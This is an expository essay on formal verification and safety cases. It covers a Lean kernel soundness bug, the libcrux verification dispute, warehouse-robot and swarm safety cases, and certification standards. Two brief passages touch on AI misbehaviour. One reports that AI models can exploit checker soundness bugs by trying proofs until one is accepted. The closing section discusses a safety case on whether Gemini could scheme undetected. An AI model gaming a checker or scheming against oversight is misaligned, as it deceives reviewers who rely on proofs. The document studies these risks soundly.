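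Errors inside a checker are rarer but have wider effects. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean proof that the Collatz conjecture is false. The conjecture is that you always reach 1 if you start from any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd. The proof was invalid, but Lean's kernel, the part that checks proofs, accepted it, as did a week-old version of nanoda, an independently written checker.

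Three days later Gopinathan traced the result to a flaw in the kernel. The flaw let Lean accept a proof of any statement, including "0 = 1" or a safety property of a dangerous program, while Lean's list of what the theorem takes as given showed nothing unusual. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, writes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* that the team produced a fix one hour after Gopinathan's report. Lean's release notes (2026) recommend that anyone who may receive dishonest proofs also update nanoda.

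Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, concludes that a second checker was not enough to detect the flaw. De Moura replies in effect that independent checking still works, because the false proof needed unrelated errors in two programs, and nanoda's developers had already fixed theirs. Both points are fair, and they suggest using current versions of several checkers. The checkers must also be designed independently. Another checker, lean4lean, had the same flaw as the kernel because its developers had copied the relevant part of the design.

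Ordinary Lean proofs do not trigger the flaw, so it is unlikely to have affected honest work. Brossard still advises organisations that use Lean for security to recheck their existing proofs with the corrected kernel. This advice applies to the proofs about Linux's camera driver and CPython, which are in Lean.

Such flaws have become more worrying now that AI writes proofs. Monniaux and Boulmé cite a finding that Coq, the proof assistant behind CompCert, has had about one critical bug a year, but they consider it highly unlikely that CompCert's developers would accidentally run into one in just the way needed to prove something false, without anybody noticing. An AI model, however, may find such a bug by trying one proof after another until the checker accepts. De Moura expects more cases, writing that "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels." AI also helps people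 find the flaws first. Six days before the fix, Lean's developers had corrected a different kernel flaw that Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol.

### libcrux: were the errors in verified code?

In early 2026 several of these problems came up together in a dispute about libcrux and hpke-rs, two cryptographic libraries from the company Cryspen. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) lists 13 vulnerabilities in them. Nine were in unverified code, including one that caused decryption failures in the messaging service Signal. By Kobeissi's account, the other four were in specifications and proofs, inside the verified boundary.

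One of the nine was a counter in hpke-rs that returned to zero after 2³² messages, which would take about 50 days at a thousand messages a second. After the reset, the library encrypted new messages with numbers it had already used with the same key, as KRACK made Wi-Fi devices do. A test that starts the counter just below its limit would reveal the bug at once.

An error in a specification involved rounding. ML-KEM, a standard for agreeing on secret keys, includes a step that expands a compressed number y of d bits. The standard requires

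⌊(3329·y + 2ᵈ⁻¹) / 2ᵈ⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. Cryspen's specification added 1,664 instead of 2ᵈ⁻¹, a constant that belongs in the opposite step. For d = 1 and y = 0, the result should be 0, but the specification gives ⌊1664/2⌋ = 832. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code*, from Kobeissi's company, states that the two formulas disagree on every input. This is true for d = 1, 4, 5 and 10, but for d = 11 they agree on about two-thirds of inputs, including zero. Trying a few values by hand would still have exposed the error.

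The program used the right formula, so a complete proof that it matched the specification would have failed and revealed the mistake. But according to Symbolic Software, the build system accepted this part of the proof without checking it, along with a lemma stating that numbers between 0 and 4,095 fit into a single bit. The project's documentation listed both as fully verified. Someone judging such a project should search the build files for skipped proofs and run the full verification.

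Cryspen's Karthikeyan Bhargavan had replied to Kobeissi's first findings on 12 February. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026), he acknowledged bugs in unverified code, including one of his own, but wrote that "no bugs have been found in the verified code". He stressed that libcrux was a pre-release and that users of a verified library must still trust its tools and test its unverified parts. Symbolic Software responded by pointing to the errors in the specification and the lemma.

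The two sides still disagree, partly over what "verified code" means. If it means the program that runs, Bhargavan's statement still holds despite these examples, because the errors were in the specification rather than the program. But users who relied on the claim that the program had been proved correct were still misled. The two sides also disagree about facts. Bhargavan writes that Cryspen accepts a change only after all the code passes verification, while Symbolic Software reports that automatic runs never include the slower proofs. The build records should settle this.

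They also dispute how serious the flaws were and how each side behaved. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen's Approach to TLS* (2026) complains that Cryspen rated the counter error "medium", blocked Symbolic Software's account, copied its fixes without credit and called its disclosures irresponsible. RustSec's *Nonce Reuse in HPKE Context* (2026), an advisory from the Rust community's security database, supports Kobeissi on severity, rating the error 9.3 out of 10, or critical. Bhargavan later said that "we did not do great with these advisories", according to flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a blog post that sides strongly with Kobeissi.

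Symbolic Software later reported five bugs in other Cryspen projects. One project, Bertie, sets up encrypted connections, and researchers had studied its cryptography with formal methods. But Bertie never checked whether a server's certificate was genuine, so an impostor could complete the connection with its own certificate. Another project rejected about three in four valid signatures of a common type, a bug that a few ordinary tests would have revealed.

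### How few faults were in what was proved

The four investigations with counts give this picture:

| Investigation | Proved code | Specification, model or proof text | Unverified code | Verification tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert, wrong-code bugs (Yang and colleagues) | 0 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Three distributed systems (Fonseca and colleagues) | 0 | 2 | 11 | 3 |
| lean-zip (Gopinathan) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
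| libcrux and hpke-rs (Kobeissi) | 0 | 4 | 9 | 0 |

Of these 39 faults, 28 were in unverified code. (Fonseca and colleagues count Verdi's memory crash among the 11, although the function that crashed came from verified code.)

The zero bug counts for proved code follow partly from logic. If a theorem is true and its assumptions hold, the code cannot violate it, so a violation means that the theorem is false or an assumption failed. The zeros are informative only if people searched the proved code thoroughly and similar unverified code has such bugs.

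Yang and colleagues designed Csmith to test the middle part of a compiler, which makes programs more efficient. It found bugs in that part of every compiler they tested except CompCert, where that part is verified and about six years of processor time revealed none. Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for errors in three verified protocols and found none, while users of four unverified systems reported 12 protocol errors in a single year. The numbers are not directly comparable, because the unverified systems are much larger and have many more users, but protocol errors are clearly common in systems that have not been proved free of them.

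The lean-zip result is weaker evidence for its theorems. The fuzzing mainly tested for memory errors, which Lean prevents in most programs, verified or not. The round-trip theorem is about recovering the original data, and it covers only files that lean-zip itself compressed, not malformed files from an attacker.

Developers have found a similar pattern in their own records over a longer time. Bhargavan reports on HACL*, a cryptographic library whose 245,000 lines of verified source code generate 135,000 lines of C and assembly. In nine years, its developers twice found errors in the specifications. Users more often found bugs in the 1,800 lines of unverified C that connect the library to different machines.

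This makes testing much more manageable. In the three distributed systems, the parts with bugs were typically only a few hundred lines long, and Fonseca and colleagues' test kit automatically detects 13 of the 16 bugs without testing any verified code. Kobeissi also found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library. The two projects differed in how clearly they documented what they had proved and whether they regularly ran the proofs.

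The counts do not show how much damage each fault could do. The missing check in lean-zip's parser affects one library, but the error in Lean's run-time library could affect any Lean program that reserves memory in the same way. The flaw in Lean's kernel, which is not included in any of these counts, could have affected any theorem checked in Lean.

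## Judging whether the proof supports a claim of safety

Suppose a developer gives a reviewer a proof and the claim "this system is safe". Even if the proof is valid, it covers only certain behaviours of a model under certain assumptions, while the claim is about a real system in use. The argument that connects the two, together with its evidence, is called a safety case. Standards and regulations require one in several industries, including rail signalling, nuclear power, and oil and gas, according to Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*

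### The parts of a safety case

A safety case starts from a top claim, such as "these robots are acceptably safe in this warehouse with trained staff". Sub-claims, usually one for each hazard, support the top claim, and evidence supports each sub-claim. A formal proof is normally evidence for one sub-claim.

The steps between levels need support too. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) uses the term "side claim" for a statement that justifies such a step. For the warehouse, one side claim is that the hazard list is complete.

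Developers should also record reasons for doubt, which engineers call defeaters. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to believe the opposite of a claim, from undercutting defeaters, which only weaken the reasons for believing it. For example, a video of a robot hitting someone rebuts the claim that robots never hit people, while evidence that the developers tested a different scanner from the one they installed undercuts it. Developers can refute a defeater or change the system to address it. Otherwise, as *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) explains, it remains a risk that somebody must accept before the system goes into use.

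### A warehouse robot with five hazards

Suppose the developers of the warehouse robot list five hazards and present this (invented) evidence:

| Hazard | Evidence | Main assumption | Recorded doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A moving robot touches someone | Proof | The scanner detects everyone, and nobody approaches faster than 1.6 metres per second | People may run, or step out from between racks |
| A robot lowers its rack outside a marked station | Proof | The robot's position reading is right | Dirt may hide a floor marker |
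| A robot drives into a closed aisle | A run-time monitor, with no misses in 300 forced attempts | Real attempts resemble the forced ones | The dispatcher may reopen an aisle too early |
| A hard stop tips a rack over | 600 test stops in bends, in which no rack fell | Loads and floors resemble those tested | Staff may stack racks higher |
| A rack comes down on a foot at a station | None | People keep their feet behind a painted line | Visitors may not know the rule |

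The strongest sentence this evidence allows is:

> If the robot behaves as modelled, its position reading is right, its scanner detects everyone to within 5 centimetres and nobody approaches faster than 1.6 metres per second, then a moving robot never touches anyone and no robot lowers its rack outside a station. In conditions like those tested, the monitor misses at most 1% of attempts to enter a closed aisle, and at most one in 200 hard stops tips a rack. At stations, people's feet are safe if they stay behind the line.

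Each of the two limits from testing holds with 95% confidence, so both hold with at least 90% confidence. The sentence does not cover blocked exits or back injuries because neither is on the list.

Someone still has to decide whether this is safe enough, and the answer depends on how often each situation arises. If robots try to enter closed aisles twice a day, a 1% miss rate means one entry every 50 days. That might be tolerable, because the proof about moving robots also covers people in the aisle. But that proof depends on the scanner, so the reviewer should check that the monitor does not rely on the scanner too.

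### What the standards accept

Developers of airliner software work to a standard called DO-178C. Its supplement DO-333, published in December 2011 and listed in the FAA's *AC 20-115D* (2017), lets them replace some tests with proofs. *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context*, by Brown, Delseny and colleagues, set out the conditions while the supplement was still in draft. The method must be sound, meaning that it never reports a property as true when it may be false. Developers must justify every assumption and check that each formula is at least as strict as the requirement it represents. If the proof is about source code, they must also show that the property still holds after compilation. They must still test the compiled program.

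Testers normally measure how much of the code their tests have exercised. If no test reaches some code, a test or requirement may be missing, or the code may be impossible to run. A proof covers every path, so this measure is no use for it, and DO-333 replaces it with four checks. According to *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013), developers verify the proof's assumptions, check that the requirements are complete, and look for outputs that depend on the wrong inputs and for code that serves no requirement.

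The completeness check establishes only that the requirements specify an output for every input condition, and the input conditions for every output. The A320's rule for its spoilers would pass, because it specifies an output for every combination of wheel load and wheel speed, but at Warsaw it kept the spoilers from deploying while the aircraft was on the runway. Moy and Ledinot acknowledge that formal methods cannot solve the general problem of detecting all missing requirements.

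IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels. At level 4, the strictest, a system in continuous use must average less than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours. A table from LDRA, which sells software-testing tools, shows that the standard recommends formal proof at levels 2 and 3 and highly recommends it at level 4. The table also shows that the standard highly recommends testing from level 2 upwards.

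A developer can follow such a recommendation without achieving much. Ladkin's *The Use of Formal Methods* gives the hypothetical example of a student intern who proves that a design meets its requirements. The company could then say it had used formal methods, but the intern may have misunderstood the requirements, or engineers may have changed the design afterwards. The reviewer therefore needs to know which property the proof establishes, and for which version of the system.

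*Proposal for Improving the Applicability of Formal Methods* (2015) criticises the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 for not requiring anyone to check safety requirements for consistency or completeness, although most errors in critical systems arise in the requirements. Ladkin suggests checking for "relative completeness", which means that the requirements exclude every danger that can be expressed in their own vocabulary. If the requirements mention a horse and a stable door, engineers must decide whether to shut the door before the horse bolts. The check can't reveal dangers outside that vocabulary, such as poisonous oil on the hinges.

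IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2024), a supplement on mathematical techniques, applies to software developed from a formal specification of its safety requirements. It says that software built with the methods recommended in 2010 may still fail while running. A new edition of IEC 61508-3, the standard's software part, reached the final-draft stage in June 2026, according to *IEC 61508-3 ED3*, a page from Albania's standards body, DPS. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

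ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, covers harm that occurs when nothing has broken, for example when a camera system mistakes a shadow for an obstacle. It classifies driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers must reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios, search for unknown ones, for example by driving in varied conditions, and argue that the remaining risk is acceptably low. A proof can help with the known scenarios, but the standard does not require proof that no unknown ones remain.

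### AERoS: a safety case for a swarm

Existing robot standards deal with individual machines, according to Abeywickrama and Wilson (2023), in *AERoS*. AERoS, their process for swarms, adapts earlier guidance for machine-learning components. Their example is a public cloakroom in which robots store and fetch jackets at events with 50 to 10,000 guests. The process has six stages:

1. **Scope.** The team describes the hazards, the surroundings, the robots and the intended behaviour. From hazards such as a blocked path, it derives safety requirements for the whole swarm.
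2. **Requirements.** The team makes these requirements measurable. For example, robots must stay below 0.25 metres per second within 3 metres of a guest, and below 0.5 within 2 metres of a trained worker. Some limits apply to normal operation and others to a swarm with faulty robots.
3. **Data.** The team decides what the tests must include, such as sloping floors and robots that cannot communicate. It also defines how to measure success. A box counts as delivered only when all four of its feet are in the delivery zone and no robot is touching it.
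4. **Behaviour.** Designers write rules for the individual robot, or let a computer evolve them, and test whether the swarm does its job.
5. **Verification.** The team chooses a method for each requirement. Simulations or physical tests suit broken wheels, which are hard to model formally, while a probabilistic model suits the question of how long robots stand still.
6. **Deployment.** Engineers record how they expect reality to differ from the tests. They then try out the swarm in a controlled area, with a way to shut down all the robots.

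At each stage, the team also completes a template argument with the evidence it has gathered. Together, the six arguments form the safety case.

A safety expert reviewed the cloakroom requirements, and Abeywickrama and Wilson checked all but one of them in simulation. They did not check the requirement that the swarm operate only where people carry devices that let the robots locate them. This is a serious gap if the speed limits near people depend on those devices, since guests may lose or forget them. The simulated arena also measures only 4 by 4 metres. If a guest stands in the middle, no robot can be more than 2.83 metres away, so the lower speed limit applies everywhere and the simulation cannot show whether a fast robot slows down in time as it approaches. Abeywickrama and Wilson leave a worked example of the whole process to future work.

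### Five questions for the developer

**Who made the hazard list, and how did others challenge it?** A good answer names the people, including some who work in the aisles, and describes at least two separate searches for hazards. It also lists what each search missed and what the team set aside. Bad answers include "Our safety engineer wrote it and management approved it" and "the model checker found no other hazards". Reviewers should write their own short list before reading the developer's, so that the developer's list doesn't limit their thinking.

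**Does each hazard trace to a formula?** A good answer shows the formula written for each hazard that has one. For the hazard of a blocked fire exit, Abeywickrama and colleagues wrote the cloakroom rule G(r = 0 ∧ a ≤ 1), where r and a are the numbers of robots in the red and amber zones. A reviewer can compare this rule with the hazard and then ask for the result, which in this case was that real robots broke the rule. The answer should also list the hazards that have no formula and give the other evidence for each. "We proved 40 properties" is a bad answer if it doesn't indicate which hazard each property excludes.

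**Which assumptions does the system monitor in use?** The warehouse robot could measure its deceleration every time it stops and raise an alarm if the brakes are weaker than the proof assumes. A good answer includes a check like this for each important assumption, what happens when the check fails, and which assumptions nobody can check. The scanner's data cannot reveal a person it failed to detect, so checking for missed detections needs another sensor, such as the bumper switch. "All our assumptions are realistic" is a bad answer because a floor that is dry during the review may be wet a month later.

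**What did the team prove again after the last change?** Suppose racks tip over in tests, so engineers soften the robot's braking from 1.5 to 1 metre per second squared. To allow for a person walking towards it, the robot must react at 4.20 metres instead of 3.02. If the distance is left at 3.02 metres, the robot may still be moving at about 0.6 metres per second when it reaches the person. The old proof is still valid, but it assumes the stronger braking.

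A good answer therefore identifies the installed version, lists the proofs and tests repeated for it, and explains why any others still apply. "We only changed a setting, not the code" is a bad answer. Repeating proofs need not take much effort. At Airbus, engineers prove that individual C functions meet their requirements, and the proofs rerun automatically during maintenance. Moy and Ledinot report that proving the functions takes less effort overall than testing them, largely because it makes maintenance easier.

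**How do incidents get back into the list?** A good answer traces a real incident through the records. For example, a worker reports that a rack grazed her shoe, the team adds a cause to the list, and an engineer changes the formula or explains why it doesn't need to change. The records should include near misses and odd behaviour that harmed nobody, like the all-zero Wi-Fi keys that users noticed before KRACK. "We have had no accidents" is a bad answer because it doesn't show that anyone would recognise a warning. "We fixed the bug" is incomplete because the same hazard may have other causes.

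### Do safety cases encourage people to see what they expect?

The people who write a safety case are trying to show that their system is safe. This invites confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Diemert and colleagues write that such bias in safety cases has contributed to severe accidents. Review does not always correct it. According to *LLMs as Judges* (2025), reviewers who have to piece the argument together from documents may mainly check its presentation.

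Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020) proposes making the search for defeaters a documented part of every case, as hazard analysis is in safety engineering. It also recommends counter-cases, which argue that the top claim is false. In *Defeater Cards* (2026), Gohar, Hunter and colleagues offer a standard form for recording who raised a doubt, why it matters, what risk remains and what should prompt a new review. They have tried it on two example systems but have not yet studied how well it works for other people.

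The evidence that these remedies work is encouraging but limited. Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 people who had worked on real safety cases. All of them used some form of review, and 12 used defeaters. One participant's organisation had written a safety case for every release of its product. When it first searched for defeaters, it found about 25 problems it had not seen before, about 12 of which were hard to fix.

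Participants also pointed out that nobody knows when to stop looking for defeaters. An author can often reword an ordinary claim as a defeater and then "resolve" it, so a long list of resolved defeaters may mean little. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) warns that an unsystematic search can itself suffer from confirmation bias.

Some methods calculate a numerical level of confidence in the top claim, but 13 of the 19 participants had a negative opinion of them. One worry was that people would trust a figure with no sound basis. Diemert and colleagues also cite Graydon and Holloway, who tried to reproduce published examples of such calculations and had little success.

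An outside review of a published AI safety case gives a more detailed example. Google DeepMind had argued that its language model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. It argued that a model would need both awareness of its situation and the ability to act undetected as well as the most skilled humans can, and that tests indicated Gemini lacked at least one of these. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues spent about four person-months examining this argument, as described in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026).

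The reviewers challenged the premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers without anyone having to hide anything, with estimated losses of at least $2 billion in the UK alone. This is a good example, although an accident doesn't show that a model could do such a thing deliberately. Their other example, a software error that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012, is weaker because the loss was below the $1 billion threshold they set for severe financial harm.

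The reviewers also concluded that the test results gave only weak support for the claim that Gemini would lack these abilities in actual use. They tried weighing the evidence numerically. This helped their own thinking, but they didn't find the resulting numbers useful. They couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide whether to deploy the model or had published it only as research.

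Both accounts show that a deliberate search can find problems that a case's writers missed or left unresolved. Neither measures how many problems remained afterwards, or whether systems reviewed this way have fewer accidents. Bloomfield helped create the review method, so a test by people with no stake in it would be stronger evidence.
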